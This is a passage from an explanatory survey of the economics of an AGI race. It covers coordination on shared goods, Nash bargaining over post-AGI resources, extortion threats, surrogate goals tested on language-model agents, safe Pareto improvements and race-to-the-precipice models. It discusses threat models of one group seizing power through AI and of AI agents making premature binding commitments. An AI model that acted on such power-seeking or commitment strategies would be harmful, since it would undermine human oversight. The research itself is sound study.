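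Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor also give a fuller example, in which each person's utility is

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

Here x is what the person spends on basic needs, y is what they spend on their private project, and g is what everyone together spends on the shared good, all in dollars. The model has 10 billion people and $100 trillion. The last column of the table applies the formula to an ordinary person, who gets nothing from the single ruler.

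| Who controls the money | Basic needs | Private projects | Shared good | Utility of an ordinary person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single ruler | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 | 0 |
| Everyone equally, without coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 | 260 |
| Everyone equally, with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion | 505 |

An extra dollar spent on basic needs adds 1/(2√x) to a person's utility, where x is the amount they have already spent on them. At $400 this falls to 0.025, which is the return on a dollar spent on the private project, so any further money is better spent there. A dollar of the shared good adds only 5 × 10⁻¹², so nobody acting alone buys any, whether they have $10,000 or $100 trillion. If all 10 billion people match each other's spending, each dollar a person gives puts $10 billion into the shared good, which is worth 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to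 them. This is twice the return on the private project, and it also exceeds the return on basic needs once a person has spent $100 on them.

The shared good is worth funding for N people who coordinate if N × 5 × 10⁻¹² exceeds 0.025, so N must be more than 5 billion. More generally, if people value a dollar of the shared good at a fraction m of a dollar of their private project, at least 1/m people must take part. The change at the threshold is abrupt. Six billion people would spend nearly everything they had on the shared good, while four billion would spend nothing on it. If 60 per cent of the people in the example didn't care about the shared good, the other 40 per cent would go back to their private projects.

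The requirement of 5 billion people comes from illustrative numbers. The authors think people may well value private aims a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared ones, and that a ratio of a few billion is somewhat plausible. A follow-up from April 2026, Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, guesses that m lies between one in a million and 1, with every power of ten in that range equally likely. On that guess, a thousand powerholders have an even chance of being enough, and a million are certain to be enough. Going from one ruler to a thousand therefore helps as much as going from a thousand to a million, and adding people after that doesn't help.

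The follow-up also considers other effects of spreading power. A larger group is more likely to include someone devoted to the best values, who could buy distant galaxies cheaply from people with little interest in them. Powerholders who disagree with one another may also reflect better than a dictator surrounded by flatterers. But a larger group is also more likely to include someone willing to destroy everything, if one person had the power to do so. In the models, the best number of powerholders is between about 10,000 and a million. The author suspects that the best number is actually higher, because the models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of people who tend to seize it. The models also assume that powerholders differ as much as randomly chosen humans do, but members of a small group that took power together would probably be more alike.

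### Free-riding and taxation

Coordination is hard because each person would do best by letting everyone else pay. In the example, someone who kept their $10,000 while the rest of the world funded the shared good would have a utility of about 755, compared with 505 if they contributed too. If everyone kept their money, each would have a utility of 260.

Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor first hoped that voluntary contracts could solve the problem, especially if superintelligent AI made deals easy to make and promises credible. One candidate is an assurance contract, in which people agree to pay only if enough others sign. If everyone must sign, one stubborn or mistaken person can block it. If only 90 per cent must sign, each person may hope that the others will reach the target without them.

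In a model where people decide simultaneously whether to sign such a contract, 1,000 people who value the shared good at 1 per cent of their private projects each sign with a probability of about 89.5 per cent, and the contract takes effect about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value the good at 0.1 per cent, the contract takes effect 99 per cent of the time. If they value it at 0.001 per cent, the contract almost never takes effect, even though each signatory would pay $1 for a benefit worth $900 to them. In every case, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody signs.

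Other contracts have similar weaknesses. Paying signatories a small sum if the contract fails doesn't discourage people from refusing to sign in the hope that it will succeed without them. Quadratic funding needs someone to supply the money that matches people's donations. Saijo and Yamato proved in 2010 that some kinds of voluntary one-shot scheme can't guarantee that everyone contributes to a public good from which nobody can be excluded. The authors spent less time on schemes with repeated rounds, where people could see who had paid before, but think one of these might work.

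Advanced technology could create a new way to free-ride. A person who expected an offer could alter their own mind so that they no longer cared about the shared good. The organisers would then leave that person out, and the others would fund what the person had originally wanted. But everyone has the same incentive, so they might all stop caring and the deal would collapse. The organisers could commit in advance to make the deal depend on everyone who had ever cared, but they would have to do so before people altered their minds. Enforcing promises would not solve this, because people who free-ride this way never promise to contribute.

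The authors therefore favour spreading power widely under a government, or a small number of governments, that can tax people to fund the goods they vote for. They argue against both one-person rule and a world of millions of independent states with no way to make anyone contribute. But taxation may force a minority to pay for things it doesn't value while the causes it favours go unfunded. Social pressure avoids compulsion, but it probably works only in communities of hundreds or thousands of people.

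Evidential cooperation in large worlds is another route, and it needs no government. The idea comes from Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* and starts from the possibility that the universe contains vast numbers of agents who reason much as we do but whom we can never contact. Under evidential decision theory, people should treat their own choices as evidence of what similar agents choose. If someone funds the shared good, that is evidence that those agents do too, and the benefits of their spending also count in favor of the choice. If the person funds a private project, the others probably fund their own, which are worthless to anyone else. The gain depends on the ratio of correlated agents who share the common aim to those who share the private aim. Nobody can expect to free-ride, and even a world dictator who accepted this way of deciding would have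 a reason to fund the shared good, so the distribution of power on Earth would matter much less. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents may be correlated mainly with those who share their values, which would shrink the gain. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, found that some groups could do better by abandoning the common compromise. MacAskill told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that the argument makes him more optimistic but that he wouldn't want to rely on it.

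### What the model implies for racing

Suppose that whichever of two rival countries wins will share power widely and tax people to fund a particular aim. A citizen who holds that aim values the results whoever pays for them, so she hardly cares which country wins. This can be true even if the winners exclude her. In the example, if they divide all the money among 6 billion of the 10 billion people, the owners would spend about $98 trillion on the shared good. An excluded person would have a utility of about 492, compared with 508 for an owner, so the rival-win value r would be about 0.97, although she would still need something to live on. In the earlier example of a level race, this would justify only about 0.03 percentage points of extra misalignment risk for each percentage point of winning probability gained.

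If one person rules, the money goes to that person's private projects, which are worth nothing to her whether the ruler is a foreigner or a compatriot. In the model, she therefore has a strong reason to prevent one-person rule in either country. She has little reason to care which of two broadly shared orders prevails, as long as both have enough people to pass the threshold.

This supports part of Aschenbrenner's argument. If the rival is a dictatorship and the citizen's own country would remain a democracy after winning, r is close to zero and winning matters a great deal. But the race could also help to create a dictator at home. MacAskill thinks any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian during the transition to superintelligence. He told 80,000 Hours that he would therefore worry much less about a coalition of democratic countries building superintelligence than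 about the United States building it alone. In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (Forethought, November 2026), Stefan Torges warned that control of sufficiently powerful AI could give one person or a small group a decisive strategic advantage.

The conclusion also depends on people in both rival countries sharing the same aim. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor describe a nationalist who values a dollar spent on the nation at 0.01 of a dollar spent on a private project, and a dollar spent on the worldwide good at 0.0001. If the nation has a billion people who feel this way, pooling money with them multiplies the value of the nationalist's dollar by 10 million, while pooling with all 10 billion people on Earth multiplies it by only 1 million. Nationalists in both countries would therefore fund their own nation's projects. If each side considered the other's projects worthless, r would be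 near zero even if both countries were model democracies. A victor that taxed and consulted only its own citizens would be especially likely to spend the money on national projects.

### Preferences that break the result

People today may not respond to the price of doing good as the model requires. They rarely give away a much larger share of their income after learning that charities achieve more per dollar than they thought. If everyone always spent 5 per cent on shared aims, the shared good would get $5 trillion of the $100 trillion from a single ruler, from uncoordinated citizens or from coordinated ones, so neither coordination nor the spread of power would make any difference. But the evidence comes from people deciding alone how much to donate, and they might choose differently when voting on a tax that everyone had to pay.

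If each extra dollar matters less than the one before, spreading power without coordination can be worse than dictatorship. Suppose 100 people each have the utility function √x + 0.1√g, where x is now all of a person's private spending and g is total spending on the shared good. A dictator with these preferences would spend about 1 per cent of all resources on the shared good, because the last dollars of private spending would add so little utility. If the 100 people divided the resources equally, they would spend only about 0.01 per cent on the shared good without coordination, but half with it.

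A dictator can even outspend a coordinated public on the shared good if people's private wants have a firm limit. Suppose there are 1,000 units of resources and each person wants exactly one unit for private use. A dictator would take one unit and spend 999 on the shared good. A hundred people who coordinated would spend 900 if they cared little enough about the shared good to satisfy their private wants first. Among the preferences tested, coordination never reduced spending on the shared good, but spreading power sometimes did.

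More spending on a shared aim is an improvement only if the aim is worth pursuing. People might agree to leave vast regions of space as nature preserves, which the authors think have no value, or to punish wrongdoers excessively, which would be worse than nothing. The private projects they gave up might have had some small value. A rival democracy united behind cruel punishments could therefore be worse than a rival dictator who filled the galaxies with statues of himself. The authors don't expect such cases to dominate, since most people's values aren't directly opposed.

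A less obvious danger is that people will agree to fund things that are useful only as means to something else. Almost any civilisation needs knowledge, growth and survival, and may come to value them for their own sake. MacAskill thinks it would be "a terrible shame" if everyone funded these and only happiness turned out to matter. People might also favour minds like their own when other kinds could flourish more with the same resources. In the model, even very selfish people will fund a shared aim if enough of them take part, so the choice of aim could matter more than how generous they are.

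A shared aim also makes a group easier to extort, because one threat can target something that all its members hate. The authors doubt that extortion would leave the group worse off overall by its own standards, but it could hurt people who care most about preventing terrible outcomes. MacAskill calls extortion his biggest worry about a world of widely distributed power and trade.

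## Bargaining theory: shares, timing and threats

Rivals who could all gain from a deal still have to agree on how to divide the gains. The share each side will accept depends on the disagreement point, which is what each gets if they make no deal. In a race to AGI, the disagreement point shifts as one side pulls ahead, so two rivals might agree to an even split one year but fail to reach any deal the next. Either side can also shift it on purpose by threatening to do something the other finds terrible.

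### The Nash bargaining solution

Efficiency alone doesn't determine the shares. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) notes that a policy of serving one player and ignoring the other is Pareto optimal, although nobody would expect two nations to agree to it.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for choosing among efficient deals. Let d₁ and d₂ be the values of the disagreement point to the two sides, and u₁ and u₂ the values of a deal. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximizes the product (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂) while leaving neither side worse off than no deal. Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions. The rule never picks a deal that could be improved for one side without hurting the other, it treats sides in identical positions identically, it gives the same result whatever scale is used to measure each side's value, and its result doesn't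 change if the parties lose options they would not have chosen.

Suppose both sides have linear preferences, care only about their own shares and have a total of 1 to divide. If the first side gets x, the product is (x − d₁)(1 − x − d₂). The two factors always add up to the same amount, so their product is largest when they are equal:

x = d₁ + (1 − d₁ − d₂)/2

Each side gets its disagreement value plus half the surplus, which is what they gain together by making a deal.

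Suppose racing carries a 20 per cent chance of destroying everything, and a deal removes this danger. If the sides are level, each expects 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 from racing. If one side is ahead and would win four times out of five, it expects 0.64 and the other expects 0.16. Once one side has a decisive strategic advantage, it can take everything without a deal.

| Stage of the race | Disagreement values | Surplus | Shares |
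|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| One side ahead, 80/20 | 0.64 and 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.74 and 0.26 |
| One side has won | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 and 0 |

More generally, if a race ends in disaster with probability q, and a side would otherwise win with probability p, its share of a deal is (1 − q)p + q/2. Danger makes the shares more equal, because it lowers the leader's expected value more than the laggard's, while the two sides split the gain from avoiding it equally. This gives a laggard a perverse incentive to make the race more dangerous. If it visibly raised the chance of disaster in the 80/20 race from 20 to 40 per cent, its share would rise from 0.26 to 0.32. Without danger, each side's share would equal its chance of winning, and linear parties would gain nothing from a deal.

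The calculation also assumes that the two sides agree about the odds. If each believes it would win 70 per cent of the races that avoid disaster, each expects 0.56 from racing. No division of a total of 1 gives both that much, so they will race even though a deal would make both safer.

### Deals made before anyone has won

A deal made before the result is known works like insurance. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* compares it to a policy against lightning, which can benefit both homeowner and insurer only if they agree to it before lightning strikes the house. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* sketches one near future in which the United States and China agree to share at least some future resources while neither knows which of them will dominate.

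Risk-averse parties have the most to gain from such insurance. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) illustrates risk aversion with an AI that prefers $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble is worth $50 on average. Such a party benefits from avoiding the gamble over who wins the race, so it has a reason to make a deal even if the race is perfectly safe.

Risk aversion also weakens a party's bargaining position. Suppose a party with square-root preferences and a party with linear preferences are in a safe race that each is equally likely to win. Each values the race at 0.5. The Nash solution gives the square-root party about 37 per cent of the resources and the linear party 63 per cent. Both do better than in the race, with values of about 0.61 and 0.63, but the risk-averse party accepts a smaller share to avoid the gamble.

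*Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* claims that deals struck in shared ignorance tend to reflect mutual benefit more than bargaining power. This is true when the race is even, but two sides that don't know who will win may still know the odds. In the 80/20 race, the leader gets a share of nearly three quarters.

A leader may also prefer to wait. If it expects its chance of winning to rise from 80 to 95 per cent while the danger stays the same, its share of a later deal would be 0.86, compared with 0.74 now. Aschenbrenner's plan to bargain with China only when the United States is clearly going to win is based on the same reasoning. Early deals are therefore most likely when neither side has a clear lead or the leader thinks waiting is dangerous.

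Signing early has risks too, because people would commit vast resources before they understood what they were giving up. Forethought suggests requiring the parties to show that they understand a deal, capping the fraction of future resources they can stake, and allowing them to cancel deals that were clearly misconceived when they signed. A commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* objects that two powers who divide space between them might still fight, threaten each other or waste resources competing. The commenter would prefer the United States and China to build one superintelligence together and give each country some influence over its decisions.

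### Bargaining before and after people are rich

Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the same bargaining procedure can give very different results once people are rich enough to meet their satiable wants, because they then have only their linear wants left to bargain over.

Suppose, for example, that one party gets 0.9 of all possible value from its first 1 per cent of resources, and the remaining 0.1 in proportion to its share of all resources. Its rival values resources linearly. If they race safely and are equally likely to win, each expects about half of what it wants. If they bargain at the start instead, the Nash bargaining solution gives the first party 1 per cent of the resources, worth about 0.90 to it, and the rival 99 per cent, worth 0.99.

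Now suppose that the first party already owns its 1 per cent and can't lose it, and that each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Both are now linear over what remains, so they split it evenly. The first party's total value rises only slightly, to about 0.95, while the rival's falls by about half, from 0.99 to about 0.50. Waiting to settle until everyone is comfortable may therefore waste the best opportunity for trade, even if nobody's underlying values have changed.

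### What a loser could still offer a victor

After a decisive victory, the loser can't bargain with its property, because the winner can take it. The loser has to offer something the winner can't seize, such as an end to resistance. If the loser could still destroy 2 per cent of the total before the winner stopped it, the disagreement values would be 0.98 and 0, and the Nash solution would give the loser 1 per cent. A loser whose utility is linear in resources would gain little from this, but one who is satiable at that level would have everything it wanted. But if Aschenbrenner is right that superintelligence could disable even a nuclear arsenal, this source of bargaining power might disappear too. A victor might also make concessions in return for sincere recognition as a legitimate ruler, though there is little reason to expect it to concede much.

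A victor might give the loser a share without getting anything in return. A victor with satiable preferences could give away nearly everything and be no worse off. Bargaining theory doesn't predict that it will, because it would be no better off either. A little goodwill or spite would therefore determine whether it gives.

A benevolent victor with linear preferences gives up some value by sharing resources, and whether it shares depends on what the loser wants. If 1 per cent of resources would fully satisfy the loser, giving it that share lowers the victor's value by 0.01 and raises the loser's from 0 to 1. The victor will do this if it gives the loser's interests more than a hundredth of the weight it gives its own. If the loser's preferences are also linear, a unit of resources is worth no more to the loser than to the victor, so the victor will keep everything unless it cares about the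 loser at least as much as about itself.

Losers with modest wants therefore have the strongest case for expecting a share from a victor who owes them nothing. People with linear preferences depend much more on an early deal, which a winner who can take everything may break.

### Threats

In an ordinary trade, each party offers something the other wants. A party making a threat commits to making the world worse by the other's standards unless it gets what it wants. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a great deal about animal mistreatment and Alice doesn't care about it at all. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she will use for things he doesn't value. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her.

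Under the Nash solution, Alice can gain by making a threat. Suppose she and Bob each have a disagreement value of 0.4 and would split a total value of 1 equally. Alice then finds a way to reduce Bob's disagreement value to 0 while lowering her own only to 0.38. The surplus is now 0.62, and splitting it equally raises Alice's share from 0.50 to 0.69 and lowers Bob's to 0.31. Alice gains most by threatening something that Bob hates and that barely harms her, so strong moral convictions weaken a party's bargaining position.

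If Bob gives in, Alice gets some of his resources but nobody mistreats any animals. The greater danger is that Alice carries out her threat, perhaps because Bob didn't believe her or had committed himself never to give in. On many moral views, a small amount of such harm could outweigh a great deal of good. Suppose a unit of resources spent on something terrible does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent well does good. If carried-out threats used 1 per cent of all resources, the harm would slightly outweigh all the good done by spending the other 99 per cent well. Trade between linear parties who find a perfect hybrid good can at most double what each gets, so a few carried-out threats would be enough to wipe out the gain.

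Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. They also doubt that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would be stable. Replying to a reader of Forethought's newsletter, one of them wrote that blackmail could remain a problem even if moral realism were true, because people might not act on the right moral view.

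The table gives their conclusions about whether trade would lead to a mostly great future, meaning one that captures most of the value it could have had.

| Type of moral view | If carried-out threats use a small but meaningful share of resources | If nobody can carry out such threats |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on good minus bad; bads don't weigh very heavily | Likely | Yes |
| Upper limit on good minus bad; bads weigh heavily | Unlikely | Yes |
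| Upper limit on good; bads counted separately | Unlikely; net value is zero at best, and probably negative if bads can outgrow goods | Yes |
| No upper limit on good; bads don't weigh heavily | Uncertain; plausible if the view is unusually compatible with others | No |
| No upper limit on good; bads weigh heavily | Unlikely | No |

Threats would therefore spoil the future according to most of the views that dividing resources could otherwise easily satisfy. But the table depends on the assumption that people carry out threats often enough to use a meaningful share of resources, and Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied this problem in depth. They note that there is little public writing on it, partly because spreading the ideas could make threats more likely. They conclude that people should try hard to prevent threats, even if that requires some sacrifice.

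### Surrogate goals

One proposed remedy is to give threateners a harmless target. According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Caspar Oesterheld suggested this in 2016 in unpublished work at the center, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems. Tobias Baumann published the idea in 2017 under the name "surrogate goals", and Yudkowsky independently proposed something similar.

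In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can extort money from her by threatening to kill her. She changes her goals so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob now threatens to make the sphere instead, so if she refuses and he carries out his threat, she survives.

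The scheme works only under fairly strict conditions. The new goal mustn't distract Alice from her ordinary aims, which is why Baumann chose an object that almost never occurs. She should also give in to threats about as often as before. Giving in more often would attract extortion, and giving in less often might lead threateners to punish her for the change by targeting her original goals. People probably can't rewrite their own goals this way, but they might be able to build AI systems with surrogate goals from the start.

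Bob must also believe that Alice really cares about the sphere. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann explains that this is hard because observers learn what someone values by watching what they do, and Alice does nothing about platinum spheres in everyday life. To convince Bob, she could spend resources on preventing them, but that would defeat part of the purpose of the surrogate goal. Bob may also have private information that makes killing her the better threat. Alice could compensate by making the sphere a more attractive target, but she would then lose more to extortion.

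Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models could adopt such a goal. In one example, a rival threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless a business leaves the local market. The surrogate threat is to burn the $100 instead. They wrote 101 scenarios and measured whether models gave in to both kinds of threat equally often. Simply instructing a model to adopt the goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked best, closely followed by a three-step method in which the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary one and responds to the translation without seeing the original. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In scenarios where money might burn for other reasons, it changed the models' behaviour by about 1 to 5 per cent, compared with about 9 per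 cent after fine-tuning.

The experiment used older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and they could only give in or refuse. It shows that a target can treat the two threats alike, but it didn't test whether a threatener would believe this and switch to burning money.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would have bargained without it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates the general idea with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert and each leave the decision to a commission of experts. If both commissions send troops to claim the desert, the countries go to war and each has a payoff of −3. If only one does, its country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1.

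The governments could instead tell their commissions to send only an unarmed leader to make the claim, and to treat a clash between two leaders as being as bad as war. Each instruction applies only if the other government gives the same one. The game's structure stays the same, so the commissions should make the same demands as before. But if both demand the desert, nobody fights and each country gets 1. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each commission claims the desert a quarter of the time, so under the original instructions war would break out one time in 16. The change raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1, and the governments can see that it can't hurt them even if they don't know the odds.

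Rivals in an AGI race might replace the dangerous contest with a harmless one that has the same odds. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) gives the example of two parties who replace a war over territory with a lottery that matches each side's chance of winning. In the 80/20 race, such a lottery would raise the leader's expected value from 0.64 to 0.8 and the laggard's from 0.16 to 0.2. But the laggard would prefer the Nash solution, which gives it 0.26, and the leader would prefer the lottery, so they could end up fighting over which improvement to adopt.

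*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) partly solves this problem for computer programs that can read each other's code. Each program keeps its original demands, but if the demands clash, it accepts a better outcome that both programs specify. Under certain assumptions, every party prefers a program that guarantees it at least its worst payoff from any efficient deal. For example, suppose two people are choosing a time to meet. Each person's favourite slot is worth 3 to them and 1 to the other person, and failing to meet is worth 0 to both, so each is guaranteed at least 1.

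When parties divide a fixed total, however, the worst efficient deal for each is the one in which its rival takes everything. The guarantee is worthless to the linear parties in the three stages of the race above, who value both defeat and disaster at 0. It helps parties that think a rival's victory would be much better than a disaster. The result also assumes that the parties commit at the same time, can verify each other's commitments, and don't expect that being willing to renegotiate will make others bargain harder.

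Later work has looked for improvements that are easier to put into practice. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check by observation, including promises not to take certain actions. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments between the players. In one of its games, two players can each dare or swerve, and each loses 9 if both dare. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and her nothing, so she would never do it voluntarily.

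The players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and let the result determine their real actions and payments. If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays her 3. They get 5 and 3, instead of the 5 and 1 they would get in the original game. If both write "dare", each loses only 2. The agreement moves every payoff halfway towards 5, so the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before, but neither can end up worse off.

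In tests on 50,000 random games of each size, from three to nine actions per player, payments made such improvements much more common and more valuable, but also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which one to use. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest achieving further gains through an outside investor, who pays the players in advance and collects money from them if they reach a wasteful outcome. Rivals for control of the whole future might struggle to find an outsider who could make the winner pay.

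Safe Pareto improvements could also encourage the aggression they are meant to make harmless. If conflict does less damage, each side may demand more, so its rival may refuse to take part. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni therefore wants parties to make the same demands whether or not the other side participates. He also worries that AI systems could make binding commitments too early. For example, two AIs might each commit to demanding 60 per cent of a resource before seeing the other's commitment. Even a sensible safety rule against AIs changing their own values could stop them from adopting surrogate goals when needed.

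A threatener can still gain from extortion under any of these schemes, because they are designed to preserve each side's bargaining power so that both have a reason to accept them. Suppose Alice could use a threat to raise her share from 0.50 to 0.69. A surrogate goal would spare the animals if talks failed, but she could still demand 0.69.

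## Race models: how sharing the prize changes risk-taking

The calculations so far have taken the danger of a race as given. Race models derive it from the rivals' choices about how much safety to give up for speed, so they can show whether a promise to share the prize would make the race safer.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability equal to the winner's s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that hurts every team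 equally.

For example, a team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.5 scores 0.3. It loses to a team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.4 and then causes a disaster four times out of five.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster from misaligned AI at 0, and a rival's safe victory at r = 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

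The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. With two teams, it depends on what they know:

- Neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, so it gains εse/μ. But it was going to win half the time anyway, and those victories are now riskier, which costs it ε/2. The gain and the cost balance at s = μ/(2e).
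- Each team knows only its own capability, x. It chooses s = x/(1 + e), so weak teams take the most risk.
- Both teams know both capabilities. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. That is worth less than s − Δ to the laggard, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore discourage the laggard by choosing s = Δ/e.

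In each case, a team whose formula gives more than 1 chooses complete safety. For example, a team with a lead of 0.2 chooses a safety level of only 0.2 when e = 1, but chooses complete safety when e is 0.2 or less.

Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall probability of disaster. The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams with μ = 1.

| What the teams know | r = 0 (e = 1) | r = 0.5 (e = 0.5) | r = 0.9 (e = 0.1) |
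|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 39% |
| Both | 67% | 42% | 10% |

Lower enmity makes every version of the race safer, but by very different amounts. When teams know only their own capability, the risk never falls below a third. As enmity approaches zero, the teams' scores bunch so closely that a team can pass many possible rivals by cutting safety only slightly.

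More teams usually make the race more dangerous. With five teams and r at 0.5, the three risks rise to 60, 72 and 67 per cent. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. At μ = 5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five.

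A high μ also makes the race safer in general, because skimping on precautions gives a team only a small advantage. With two teams, r = 0 and μ = 2, the risks are 0, 33 and 42 per cent. Ignorance is always safest in this model. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, because teams that learn where they stand may find that they need to take risks.

### What a promise to share does

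If two teams with linear preferences each promise the loser a third of the resources, losing is worth half as much as winning, so r is 0.5 on the model's scale. A third is less than the half needed in the earlier one-sided example, because a mutual promise also makes winning less valuable.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added a more general promise to the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. The winner gives a fraction τ of the prize to good causes, and each firm values a donated dollar at 1 − d of a dollar it wins itself. The gap between winning and losing shrinks as if enmity had fallen to

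e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

If the winner donates everything, winners and losers end up equally well off, so nobody gains by cutting safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

Firms must still want to sign, and a weak clause can be worse for them than none, even when a strong one would benefit them. With two firms, e = 0.5, μ = 2 and known capabilities, the risk without a clause is 23 per cent and each firm's expected payoff is about 0.578. If d is 0.4, a promise to donate half the prize lowers that payoff to 0.575, because the firms give away more than they gain in safety. A promise to donate the whole prize raises it to 0.6.

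A firm that already knows it is ahead may also sign. Suppose its lead is small enough that it would choose a safety level of 0.5 if it didn't sign. At d = 0.4, donating 62.5 per cent of the prize would let it choose complete safety and raise its expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.75. But a leader far enough ahead that it would choose complete safety anyway has no selfish reason to sign. In general, firms are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous.

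### Decisive races and luck

In Armstrong's model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds an element of luck. Its "decisiveness" parameter measures how much a lead improves a state's odds. A lead of 0.2 gives a 73 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 5 and a 98 per cent chance when it is 20.

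More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. Emery-Xu and colleagues agree that enmity makes states less careful, but they find that a very decisive race can be almost as dangerous as possible even when enmity is low. In such a race, giving the loser a modest share of the prize might do little to reduce the danger.

Their results on information differ from Armstrong's. Publishing both sides' capabilities is more dangerous than keeping them private only if the race is decisive. Otherwise it helps, because rivals who discover they are far apart compete less. Their example of the effect of decisiveness is the atomic bomb. American, German and Soviet scientists published important results on fission while nobody knew how much uranium a bomb would need. Once the United States was confident a bomb would work, it spent heavily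 and went ahead with the first test despite Edward Teller's fear that an explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

### How large the share must be

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies that choose how much computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize worth half the industry's total value.

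| How the companies compete | Months from automated coding to AI better than top human experts | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| They race for the whole prize | 18 | 75% |
| Speed affects the odds half as much | 29 | 49% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 55 | 12% |
| One rule sets the best common pace | 69 | 6% |

Gan models the third case as a lottery. A company that doesn't mind risk values an equal chance of winning the prize as much as an equal share of it, so this row also shows the effect of splitting the prize equally. Under Gan's formula, splitting half the prize equally and racing for the rest has the same effect as halving the influence of speed. This would lower the risk to 49 per cent, a reduction well under half as large as the one from splitting the whole prize.

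Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House accord on superintelligence, which six American AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord requires safety audits but leaves the rewards for speed unchanged, so in the model it doesn't slow the race.

Tan (2025) reaches a harsher conclusion about small shares in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two countries each decide when to deploy AGI. The prize is worth V, deployment costs I, the AI is aligned with probability π, and misalignment costs each country D. If the loser gets a share S of the prize, the payoffs are

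Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares leading with following. A country prefers to lead whenever V is greater than I/[(1 − 2S)π], however bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose I is 1, π is 0.9 and D is 100. If the winner takes everything, countries deploy once the prize is worth 1.1, but the leader's expected value from deploying is positive only when the prize is worth more than 12.2. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Giving the loser a quarter of the prize moves the thresholds to 2.2 and 16.3, so the region remains. It disappears only when the loser's share reaches about 48 per cent, and the required share approaches half as the catastrophe gets worse.

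Tan's result assumes that if a country waits, its rival deploys at the same moment with an equally unsafe AI. Waiting therefore makes nobody safer, and the harm from a catastrophe cancels out. It would no longer cancel out if waiting gave both countries more time for safety research.

### Whether rivals can hold back together

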